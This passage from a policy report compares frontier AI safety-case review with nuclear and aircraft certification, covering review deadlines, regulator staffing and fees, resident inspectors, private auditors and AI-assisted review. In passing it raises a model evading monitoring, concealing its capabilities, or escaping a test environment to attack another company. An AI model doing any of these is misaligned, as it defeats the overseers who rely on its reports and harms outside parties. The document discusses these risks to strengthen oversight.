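The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in March 2003 and received it in August 2011, after about 200,000 hours of work by FAA staff. But the aircraft did not fly until December 2009, so Boeing spent most of those years designing and building it. The process also missed a serious fault, and the FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery failures.

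### Why the ratios mislead

NuScale's review took 41 months, about 42 times as long as the US window for AI models and 60 times as long as METR's shorter review. The 787's review took about 100 times as long as the US window. AI reviews are very short by comparison, though these ratios don't account for how long each product lasts.

The NRC's approval of the first NuScale design is valid for 15 years, according to *Application Documents for the NuScale US600 Design*, and a reactor built to that design could run for decades. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the leading AI model kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day review would equal about 60% of that time, while NuScale's review equaled 23% of its 15-year approval period, so the AI review would be proportionally longer. This comparison overstates the difference, because a model that has lost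 the lead may stay on sale for many months.

Comparing working hours avoids treating a month of one review as equal to a month of another. If METR's "small team" was five people working full-time, its three-week review took about 600 hours. The NuScale review would then have taken around 400 times as much work, though it lasted only 60 times as many days. Part of the difference is scope. The NRC examined everything from valves to the core's behaviour in an accident, while METR examined one developer's argument about one category of risk. Most government tests of AI models also cover only some of the ways a model could cause harm.

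### Fitting a merits review into a product cycle

If models hold the lead for a median of seven weeks, a new one would take it about seven times a year. A single team could review each new leader with time to spare if a review took three weeks, but it would fall behind if a review took seven and a half. If the five leading laboratories together released 20 models or major updates a year, reviewing them all would take 60 team-weeks at three weeks each and about 150 at seven and a half. The regulator could hire more teams, change what it reviews and when, or both.

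Much of the work can start while the model is still being trained. Reviewers can agree on the claims and thresholds, check how the developer filters its data, build their own exercises and recruit people for the human baseline. NRC staff found that early meetings with NuScale settled some issues before the application arrived. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected that early work should not become an extension of the review under another name. The objection is fair in that early work should count towards the length of a review, but for AI that work would overlap with training.

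Starting a review early is risky because the design may change after reviewers examine it, as happened with NuScale's valve. The NRC now wants applicants to list every part of a design that may still change. An AI developer could do the same, but reviewers would still have to repeat the decisive tests on the final version.

For later models, reviewers could examine only what has changed. Finan calls this a "delta-only" review and recommends it to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) for repeat reactor designs. An AI developer would list its changes to the training, tools and safeguards, then explain which claims in the last safety case still hold. A tested procedure for taking a model offline might carry over, but capability results usually would not, because further training to make a model better at programming can also make it better at hacking.

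Small changes also add up. Ten updates that each raise a test score by 2% raise it by 22% in total, though none of them looks important alone. Reviewers should therefore compare a new version with the last one they examined in full. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved as a variant of an older aircraft, shows the danger of relying too heavily on an earlier approval.

A shared safety case for a family of models would save more time. NuScale used topical reports, which let the NRC approve a design feature or method once so that later applications could cite it. An AI developer could seek the same kind of approval for how it protects model weights or responds to incidents. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes something similar for disclosure. A developer would produce a risk report covering its models at least every six months, and a new system card only when a model is materially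 more capable or has materially weaker safeguards. A shared safety case would need a stated limit on capability, because a stronger model might evade monitoring that worked on its predecessors.

Staged release gives reviewers more time while letting some people use the model. The developer might begin with a few dozen vetted companies, then open the model to paying customers, and allow downloads last, if at all. Reviewers could use evidence from each stage to decide whether to approve the next, if they had the power to withhold approval. A small trial may still miss a rare failure, and staged release doesn't address the risks of the company using the model internally before the first stage.

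### What happens when the deadline passes

Suppose a regulator has two teams, each needing three weeks per model, and a 30-day deadline for each review. Four developers submit models on the same day. The teams finish two reviews on day 21 and the other two on day 42. If developers may release at the deadline even without a finished review, two of the four models go out with their reviews unfinished. If developers have to wait for the reviews, those two models are 12 days late.

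OpenAI proposed the first of these rules on 2 June 2026, in a blueprint for US federal law. Once the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a model. If it missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could deploy "without penalty".

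On 18 June, Fatima Faisal Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to the centre's capacity, and would be weakest when the centre's staff were most overloaded. She suggested matching the centre's funding to the number of evaluations, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example above, a two-week extension would be enough to finish all four reviews.

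She is right about the incentives. Under automatic permission, a developer gains by submitting in a busy month or answering questions slowly, and a government that wants less regulation can get it by leaving posts unfilled. The EU's arrangement shares some of this weakness, although the AI Office can still order changes or a withdrawal after release.

Making developers wait also does harm. A useful model could be delayed because the regulator lost its only biologist, and officials might take longer than necessary because the public would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a delay. But the wait would also give developers a reason to support a bigger budget for the regulator, just as drug companies pay fees in return for review deadlines.

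Under one enforcement option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could treat it as a violation if an independent evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. The agency could then seek a fine or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem. This would discourage developers from handing over a model at the last minute. But penalizing a developer would be unfair if the evaluator was short of staff, so the rule would have to distinguish a late submission from a slow review.

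A workable deadline could combine these ideas. The clock would start when the regulator received a complete file and stop whenever it was waiting for the developer's answers. If the review was unfinished at the deadline, the regulator would get one short extension and would have to explain the delay publicly. After that, the developer could release the model only in stages, and the regulator could stop the next stage. This would still fail if the regulator fell behind every month, because extensions help with a temporary rush, not a permanent shortage of reviewers.

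## The nuclear regulator as a benchmark: staff, fees and resident inspectors

A regulator will always be short of reviewers unless it can pay them in quiet years as well as busy ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this by charging the nuclear industry for a permanent staff of about 2,800, including inspectors who work full-time at the plants.

### Staff per reactor

Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. That was enough for 2,802 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each one person's full-time work for a year). In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, published in April 2026, the agency requested $892.3 million and 2,606 FTEs for the following year. It expected to oversee 95 operating power reactors.

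The NRC's staff for operating reactors, including their share of the agency's administrators, came to 1,747. A few of these staff oversee research reactors and similar facilities. That is about 18 people and $6.4 million per reactor. Dividing the agency's total 2026 staff by the 95 reactors gives almost 30 people per reactor, which is too high because the NRC also regulates nuclear fuel factories, waste and the radioactive materials that hospitals use.

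The table covers all the NRC's work on reactors, both operating and new.

| Work on reactors | FTEs, 2026 budget | Share | FTEs, 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 481 | 22% | 464 |
| Inspection and other oversight | 493 | 23% | 454 |
| Research | 156 | 7% | 134 |
| Supervisors and support staff in the reactor programme | 363 | 17% | 329 |
| Training, rule-writing, emergency response and other work | 205 | 10% | 201 |
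| Share of agency-wide support, such as computing, finance and legal advice | 451 | 21% | 429 |
| Total | 2,149 | 100% | 2,011 |

For every 100 people who license or inspect reactors, the NRC employs about 120 others. At that ratio, an AI regulator that wanted 50 reviewers would need about 110 staff in total. Some of the other staff, such as the researchers who maintain the NRC's simulation codes, directly improve the reviews.

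The NRC also budgets for particular kinds of review. The figures below are for 2027 alone and leave out overheads.

| Type of review | Number | FTEs for each | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a small reactor design | 1 | 15 | $3.7 million |
| Combined construction and operating licence | 1 | 14 | $4.0 million |
| Construction permit for an advanced reactor | 7 | 7 | $2.2 million |
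| Licence renewal | 11 | 4 | $1.1 million |
| Advice before an application | 13 | 1.4 | $0.4 million |

The NRC's seven full-time equivalents (FTEs) for a construction permit are close to the eight people that the EU AI Office's safety unit could assign to each leading AI laboratory. But the NRC's seven FTEs can be made up of small amounts of time from many specialists, who have inspectors and researchers elsewhere in the agency to help them.

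### How the NRC charges for its work

US law requires the NRC to recover nearly all its budget from the industry, apart from certain activities that taxpayers fund. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. The agency subtracts $152.6 million for the taxpayer-funded activities, such as preparing rules for new types of reactor. This leaves about $819 million, or 84% of the budget, for the industry to pay.
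2. It estimates how much it will earn by charging companies for the hours it spends on their reviews, inspections and special projects. For 2026 it expected $188.2 million.
3. It divides the remaining $630.6 million among licence holders as annual fees. Each operating power reactor owes $5.554 million, plus $325,000 towards the regulation of spent fuel storage and closed reactors.

Annual fees bring in about 77% of the NRC's fee income, which lets the agency keep its specialists when it receives few applications. Between 2025 and 2026, expected income from hourly fees fell by $17 million and annual fees rose by $27 million. Annual fees cannot keep rising indefinitely, because Congress has told the agency to keep the annual reactor fee within its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, as far as practicable.

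The NRC sets its hourly rate of $337 by dividing $788.9 million in costs by the 2.34 million hours that its staff spend directly on regulatory work. About $154 of the rate pays for the people doing that work, and the rest covers supervisors, computing, administration and other support.

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, lets applicants with advanced reactor designs pay only for the direct work. Their rate for 2026 is $154, and taxpayers cover the remaining cost.

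Suppose the NRC spends 2,000 hours in a year inspecting a plant with one reactor, and 1,000 hours reviewing a change to its licence. At the 2026 rates, the owner would pay:

- Annual fees: $5,879,000
- Inspections: 2,000 × $337 = $674,000
- Licence change: 1,000 × $337 = $337,000
- Total: $6,890,000

An advanced-reactor applicant would pay the nuclear regulator $154,000 for a 1,000-hour review. If METR's three-week review of Anthropic took 600 hours, it would cost about $202,000 at the regulator's full hourly rate, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

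The new fee rule, which took effect in August 2026, also introduced the fixed caps on service fees that Executive Order 14300 called for. A cap protects applicants from open-ended bills, but it gives the agency a financial reason to stop asking questions once the cap is reached. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, would go further by cutting or abolishing application fees and having Congress fund the agency from general taxation. That would help small companies with new designs, but it would make the NRC's staffing depend more on each year's budget negotiations.

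### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Its predecessor began a trial of this in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC posted 20 inspectors in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident then sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had them.

According to the NRC, it had about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. An older NRC staffing policy assigned two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes the current minimum as two "at every operating reactor". Two for each of the 95 reactors would be 190 inspectors, more than the 2022 total, so the minimum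 probably applies to each site.

A federal rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires plant owners to give resident inspectors a private office with full access to the facility. The inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, and watch tests and repairs. They also check the plant's records of past problems to see whether the owner fixed them. Employees can bring safety concerns directly to the inspectors. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) also requires resident inspectors to track new equipment problems and possible adverse trends outside their formal inspections. Specialists from regional offices carry out other inspections.

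Owners should not be able to predict when an inspector will appear. At fuel factories with resident inspectors, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) calls for at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, at weekends or on holidays, without a regular pattern.

Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC tries to stop them becoming too close to plant staff. They must disclose existing relationships with plant employees, and the agency discourages them from socialising with anyone who works there. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, issued in March 2025, each resident spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers are supposed to watch each inspector at work at least once a year, and must record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. The rules also count hostility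 towards a company as a loss of objectivity.

The agency also limits how long a resident can stay at one site, but it has relaxed this limit over time. The limit was five years in 1997, when staff thought it had helped keep inspectors objective but were already planning a trial of seven (NRC, 1997). The agency's 2022 description of the programme gives a limit of seven years. In June 2026 the NRC raised it to ten at fuel factories. Longer postings keep inspectors who know the plant well, but they also allow more time for friendships that could affect an inspector's judgement.

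The evidence that resident inspectors find problems is weaker than one might expect after 50 years. In its *Resident Inspector Program*, the NRC claims that residents have "directly contributed to plant safety", but it is judging its own programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised the NRC, calls them essentially the agency's first line of defence. Neither supports its claim by comparing plants that have residents with similar plants that don't, which the United States has not had since 1981.

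Residents can also miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years, and the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant. Residents are better placed to notice a skipped test or an ignored alarm than damage hidden under insulation. Similarly, an inspector at an AI company would probably be good at noticing that staff had overridden a monitoring alert but poor at detecting that a model was concealing what it could do.

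### A resident posting at an AI developer

NRC staff spend an average of 1,481 of their roughly 2,080 paid hours a year on direct work. Keeping one inspector on duty throughout office hours therefore takes about 1.4 people, so two per site is close to the practical minimum. Placing two at each of the five leading AI developers would take ten inspectors.

Ten resident inspectors would probably be too few for AI, because the work at each developer calls for at least a machine-learning researcher, a security specialist and an assurance engineer. Three residents at each of five developers would make 15. The NRC also has roughly two other oversight staff for each resident, and at that ratio 15 residents would need about 30 colleagues at headquarters. The total of 45 is slightly more than the number of staff in the EU AI Office's whole safety unit in mid-2026.

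Training runs also continue overnight. Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours would take about six people per developer, or 30 in total. The NRC instead sends inspectors at unpredictable times, and an AI regulator could combine such visits with automatic alerts to an inspector on call.

At the full NRC rate, each person would cost about $500,000 a year, so the 45-person version would cost about $22 million. Salary and benefits make up about $228,000 of the cost per person. If salary and benefits alone were $500,000 per person, the total would rise to about $35 million.

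Resident inspectors at an AI company would need accounts on its internal systems and a desk in its offices, as METR's team already has at Anthropic. Employees who approached the inspectors would need legal protection.

### How quickly the NRC has shrunk

The NRC lost 211 people and hired 279 in the 2024 fiscal year. In 2025, 335 left and only 105 joined. For 2026, the NRC projected 346 departures and 186 arrivals. If that projection was right, the agency lost a net 390 people across 2025 and 2026, about 14% of its workforce.

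The NRC attributes the rise in departures in 2025 mainly to a federal programme that let employees agree to resign or retire at a later date. But by its own count, only 23 people left under that programme in 2025, while total departures rose by 124. Another 90 left under it early in the 2026 fiscal year. The drop in hiring reduced staff numbers more than the rise in departures did, because the agency hired 174 fewer people in 2025 than in 2024. A government can therefore shrink a regulator quickly without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the people who leave.

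Replacing experienced staff takes longer. The NRC reports that it often recruits well at the entry level and spends heavily on training, but struggles to keep people when they become most valuable to private companies. Its most urgent needs include resident inspectors and senior engineers who analyse risk. It had not used the special hiring powers Congress gave it in the ADVANCE Act, because it expected a reorganisation and other savings to reduce its staffing needs.

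The agency announced that reorganisation in February 2026. Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, reported plans for a dedicated office to license advanced reactors, alongside cuts to safety and security inspections. On 25 March the commissioners approved a new inspection programme. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the programme, earlier savings and proposed changes to security inspections will together cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC says resident inspectors will keep their central role.

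The NRC will also stop leading the exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that plant owners will run them after 2028, with the NRC observing. An agency can observe with fewer people, but it no longer chooses how to test the guards.

Reactor research would lose the largest share of its staff, falling 28% from 185 people in the 2025 budget to 134 in the 2027 request, compared with cuts of 8% in licensing and 12% in oversight. Some of this research lets the NRC check a company's calculations independently, so reviews could continue on schedule while the agency relies more on what applicants tell it.

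The NRC justifies the inspection cuts partly by citing the improvement in plants' safety records over 25 years. That is a reasonable argument for inspecting good plants less often, but the plants achieved those records under the heavier inspection programme. It will take years to learn whether they can maintain them with less inspection.

Congress's response has been divided. At a hearing in May, senators questioned the commissioners about departures and recruitment (Nuclear News, *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*, 2026). A senator who supports the reforms called the agency's progress encouraging but said its most consequential work was still to come (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget*, 2026).

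The agency's workload is growing, with seven construction permits for advanced reactors under review in the 2027 plan. It expects simpler procedures and AI tools to save staff time.

### Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation

An NRC applicant mostly has to show that its reactor meets detailed rules. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is a closer model for AI, because it assesses safety cases. Its standard licence conditions require operators to produce safety cases and review them periodically. ONR can also hold up a project at important stages, such as the arrival of the first nuclear fuel, until the operator has made an adequate case for continuing.

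The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) employed roughly 700 people in the mid-2020s. Britain had only nine operating power reactors, but ONR also regulates the huge Sellafield waste site, closed power stations and parts of the nuclear weapons programme, so its staff-to-reactor ratio is a poor guide to how many staff each reactor requires. Its inspectors specialise in subjects such as structural integrity, control systems, chemistry, human error and fault analysis. Several specialists may each assess part of a safety case, and a project inspector then combines their findings into a recommendation.

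Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge a safety case against ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles. The current edition dates from 2014, and ONR revised it in 2020. The principles guide inspectors' judgement but do not specify exactly what companies must build. One principle is that a safety case should be accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its purpose.

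The principles also contain numerical targets. For a member of the public, the yearly risk of death from accidents at a site should be below 1 in 10,000, and the goal is 1 in a million. If a site's risk lies between these figures, the company still has to show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

An AI regulator could not yet set targets like these, because nobody can reliably estimate the yearly risk from a frontier model. But it could publish principles on other matters, such as how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, or when two pieces of evidence count as independent. These would give new inspectors a common standard, which outsiders could criticise. The American framework for testing AI models offers neither advantage because it is unpublished.

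ONR recovers more than 95% of its costs from the companies it regulates, largely by charging for its staff's time. If an AI regulator charged the same way, a developer that submitted a confusing safety case would pay for the extra hours needed to understand it, so it would have a reason to write a clearer one.

### What carries over to AI

The argument for keeping permanent expert staff is at least as strong in AI as in nuclear power. If a regulator starts hiring only when it receives a safety case, the developer may release its next model before the new reviewers are ready. Resident inspectors would also be useful, especially for checking claims about how a company monitors its models and responds to incidents.

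Cost recovery would work for AI too, but the regulator's income would be less stable because so few companies would pay fees. One reactor's annual fee is about 0.7% of the NRC's fee income, so the agency can easily cope when a plant closes. If five AI developers shared the cost equally, each would pay 20%. A merger or a dispute with one company could leave a serious gap in the regulator's budget.

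Nuclear inspectors have the advantage that the plants they oversee change slowly. Some operators are applying to run their plants for up to 80 years, so an inspector's knowledge of a plant stays useful throughout a posting. If the leading AI model continues to change about every seven weeks, a resident inspector who spent seven years at a developer would see the lead change about 50 times. The inspector's knowledge of the company's habits might last, but knowledge of any one model would soon be out of date.

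The NRC can also use decades of operating records and settled physics to predict where accidents are likely to start. Its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) instructs inspectors to use each plant's calculated risks to choose which equipment and activities to examine. Inspectors of AI systems have no comparable record of failures, so they would have to check more widely and accept that many checks would find nothing. The NRC's staffing per site may therefore be too low a benchmark for AI.

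## Delegating review to companies and private auditors: the lesson of aircraft certification

A government that cannot hire enough reviewers can delegate most of the work. The FAA, which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, has done this for decades. It lets engineers employed by Boeing and other manufacturers decide, on its behalf, whether their employer's aircraft meet the safety rules. Some proposals for AI would give private auditors a similar job.

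### How the FAA delegates its work

US law allows the FAA to delegate testing, inspection and other certification work to qualified private people and organisations. The FAA says it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry alone. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA's aircraft certification service had about 1,300 people at the time.

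GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, counted about 13,600 of these delegates, who carried out 90% of certification activities. The count includes doctors who examine pilots, so it is a poor measure of delegation in aircraft design. GAO saw the system's main strength as freeing the FAA's limited staff for the most safety-critical work.

Large manufacturers work under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005. The FAA authorises a company to run an internal unit whose engineers check designs and test results against the rules and sign the findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA oversees the unit and keeps some findings for its own staff. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

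*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. Boeing's unit had 1,500 people, or 60 for each of those 25. The FAA engineers also had to make the findings that the agency had not delegated. Nobody had a sound basis for judging whether 47 was enough, because a 2015 audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, had already found that the agency lacked a comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed for this oversight.

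Delegation still has a good record. Most of the world's aviation authorities use it, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the aircraft's certification. Airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. But delegates mostly check familiar parts against detailed rules, and the 737 MAX shows that delegation can fail when a part is new.

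### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

The size and position of the MAX's new engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with older models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

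Boeing designed MCAS for extreme high-speed turns. During development, it extended the system to low speeds within normal flight and greatly increased its power to lower the nose. These changes should have prompted a review of the safety assessments, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the assessments were not consistently updated, and nobody identified how the change might add to the pilots' workload. Boeing also failed to submit certification documents describing the increase in power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

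The FAA's test pilots were flying the aircraft in the summer of 2016 and knew about the low-speed change, but Courthouse News reports that the engineers responsible for certification were not told. Boeing told other FAA staff about the change in briefings but played down its importance. The agency relied on manufacturers to identify which changes from an older model were significant, and Boeing had not listed MCAS as one. The FAA eventually delegated the plans for the flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS.

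The FAA kept the evaluation of pilot training for itself, but its board responsible for training did not fully understand MCAS because the description of the system had been taken out of the draft pilots' manual. The board therefore could not judge what pilots needed to learn.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before, when an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain left this out of the maintenance log. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

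FAA engineers first asked Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes. Gates reports that the engineers concluded an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked or how it might affect other systems. FAA managers were still reviewing the engineers' report when the second aircraft crashed. They never finalised it, because they considered it "overtaken by events".

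### Expertise, information and pressure

The FAA's most immediate problem was missing information. Its engineers, however skilled, could not question a change they did not know about. The documents Boeing did submit were long and fragmented, and none evaluated MCAS as a complete system.

Lack of expertise made this worse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and that some of the engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects. The agency also had very few experts on how pilots interact with machines, although Boeing's safety assessment depended on assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. The panel blamed the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, combined with its limited involvement. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) put this more strongly, summarising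 the panel as finding that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

Pressure affected both Boeing and the FAA. DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing's unit was not independent enough of the company. Boeing managers had pushed delegates to approve findings without enough time to review them, and the FAA's own engineers worked in a culture driven by certification schedules. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had ignored warnings from its specialist engineers. The committee also found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, even under the closer scrutiny that followed the crashes.

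These problems call for different remedies, because hiring engineers would not have stopped Boeing from withholding documents, and a disclosure law would not have given the FAA staff who could interpret them. But the problems also make each other worse. An agency with few specialists delegates more, so its staff see less of the design and become worse at choosing which parts of the review to keep.

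The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and an FAA captured by the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the less partisan investigations support much of it. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The MAX would therefore have passed a process check, but it lacked a merits review of the system that caused its crashes.

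### Reform since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve each new member of a design company's ODA unit, and bars companies from interfering with members' work for the agency.

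The law did not end the pressure on delegates. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly over an allegation that an employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX to meet a delivery schedule, although the delegate had found that the plane did not meet the standards. It is somewhat encouraging that the allegation reached the FAA. Later that month, the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a job the FAA had taken back after the MAX crashes and later production problems with the 787.

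DOT OIG made 14 recommendations in its 2021 report, and two were still open more than five years later, in June 2026. One of the two was for the FAA to update its rule on changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. That rule had let Boeing treat MCAS as a minor change.

### The case for private AI auditors

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a system that would work as follows:

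1. A government commission licenses several private bodies, which write safety standards and audit developers against them.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies, which certifies it and audits it every year.
3. Victims cannot sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
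4. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

A private body could pay more than a public agency, which would narrow the gap with developers' salaries. It could also change its tests without waiting for new regulations. If several states recognised the same body, they would not each need to find their own biologist. Ball adds that competing bodies could try different methods, including AI tools, and that a specialised private auditor would probably know more about a developer than an ordinary regulator would.

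These are real advantages, particularly speed. But the protection from lawsuits covers only misuse by others. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, so the offer gives it less reason to have an auditor examine that risk.

### The case against them

The first objection is that the company under review pays the reviewer. Boeing's delegates were its own employees. An AI auditor would be a separate company, but it could still lose much of its income by rejecting a safety case, because there are so few leading laboratories to serve. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities created by the banks that paid them.

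Competition could then lower standards, since developers would be free to choose the most lenient auditor. Ball responds that a careful company has a reason to avoid a lax auditor, because if the commission revokes an auditor's licence, every developer that the auditor certified loses its protection from lawsuits.

The threat of revoking an auditor's licence is only useful if developers believe the commission would carry it out. Suppose one auditor certifies three of the five leading laboratories and misses a serious fault at one of them. Revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including two that may have done nothing wrong, so a government might well hesitate. Smaller penalties, such as fining the auditor or suspending it from one type of review, would be more credible. A regulator could also assign auditors to developers and pay them from fees charged to developers. That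 would remove most of the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors, but also much of the competition that Ball wants.

The remaining objection is that the state could lose the ability to judge its auditors. People learn to review safety cases by reviewing them, so if private bodies do all the reviews, public staff get little practice, and the best of them leave for the auditors. Ball acknowledges that the private bodies would need people from the AI industry, some with a financial stake in it. He suggests making staff sell their shares and limiting the proportion who come from industry. His outline of the commission covers its members and powers but doesn't say how many technical staff it would have, which is the number that mattered most at the FAA's Boeing office.

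Delegating review is also harder in AI. An aircraft delegate can usually compare a part with a written standard, and the FAA can check a sample of the results. Frontier safety cases have few settled standards, so reviewing much of one is like reviewing MCAS, a new system whose dangers depend on how it interacts with everything else.

### How much expertise it takes to oversee an auditor

Overseeing auditors takes fewer people than reviewing every safety case, but those people have to be about as good as the auditors. As a rough estimate, if there were 20 models or major updates a year, each with four kinds of risk to review, and each risk took 600 hours (the estimate used earlier for METR's shorter review of Anthropic), a regulator would need 48,000 hours to review everything. That is about 32 people at the NRC's average of 1,481 hours of direct work a year. Repeating the auditors' reviews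 for only four of the 20 would take 9,600 hours, or between six and seven people.

In practice the regulator would need more than seven reviewers. A merits review draws on five fields, and if the regulator had only one person in each, it would lose its expertise in a field whenever someone resigned. Having two people in each field requires ten reviewers, plus managers and support staff. Delegation therefore cuts reviewing hours by 80% but the number of reviewers by only about 70%.

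Random checks would also often miss serious errors. If the auditors made serious errors in reviewing two of the 20 models, a regulator that repeated four reviews chosen at random would have only a 37% chance of picking at least one of the two. It would do better to choose the models with the newest capabilities or the least tested safeguards, but this takes staff who follow the technology closely and can see the developer's full list of changes. The FAA let Boeing decide which changes were significant, and an AI regulator would repeat that mistake if it examined only what the auditor flagged.

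California's planned registry of auditors and the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 both depend on someone in government having this ability. Several signs would show that a public body has too little of it:

- Its staff cannot explain, from the file alone, how a developer's main safeguard works and what would make it fail. The FAA's engineers discovered this problem with MCAS only after 189 people had died.
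- It delegates a question because it has nobody who could answer it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to have enough experienced engineers that staffing never decided which findings it kept.
- It has never overturned an auditor's conclusion on technical grounds, and its objections are all about missing documents or late filings.
- It learns about an important change to a model from an accident or a newspaper.

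A regulator could also test both its auditors and its own staff before anything goes wrong, by giving them a safety case it has written with a serious hidden flaw, such as hacking exercises that are far too easy. A miss by the auditors would reveal a weakness in their reviews, and if the regulator's staff missed the flaw too, they would not yet be able to oversee auditors.

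## Using AI systems to help review safety cases

A regulator with only ten reviewers could give them AI tools to help review safety cases. A language model can read a long safety case in minutes, and companies in other industries have begun using models to draft them. How far a reviewer can rely on a model depends on the task, especially on whether anyone would notice the model's mistakes.

| Task | Likely error | How staff would notice |
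|---|---|---|
| Searching and summarising the file | The summary invents a result or leaves out a damaging one | Follow each statement to its page, and read a random sample of the file unaided |
| Checking consistency and citations | The tool misses a contradiction or misreads a source | Use ordinary software to confirm that each cited document exists, then open a sample |
| Proposing defeaters | The list is full of irrelevant objections or lacks an important one | Compare it with a list that people wrote separately |
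| Writing and running tests | The exercises are too easy, or a broken tool makes the model look weak | Run the tests on a model with known abilities, and read transcripts |
| Judging whether the argument holds | The verdict is persuasive but wrong | Ask a second expert who has not seen the verdict |

When an AI system helps review a safety case, the details it invents are easier to catch than the ones it omits. A reviewer who looks up an invented study will soon find that it doesn't exist, but a summary that leaves out the one failed test looks complete. A wrong verdict on the whole safety case is the hardest error to catch, because experts can disagree about the right answer and an accident may be the first clear sign of the mistake.

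### The FDA's assistant

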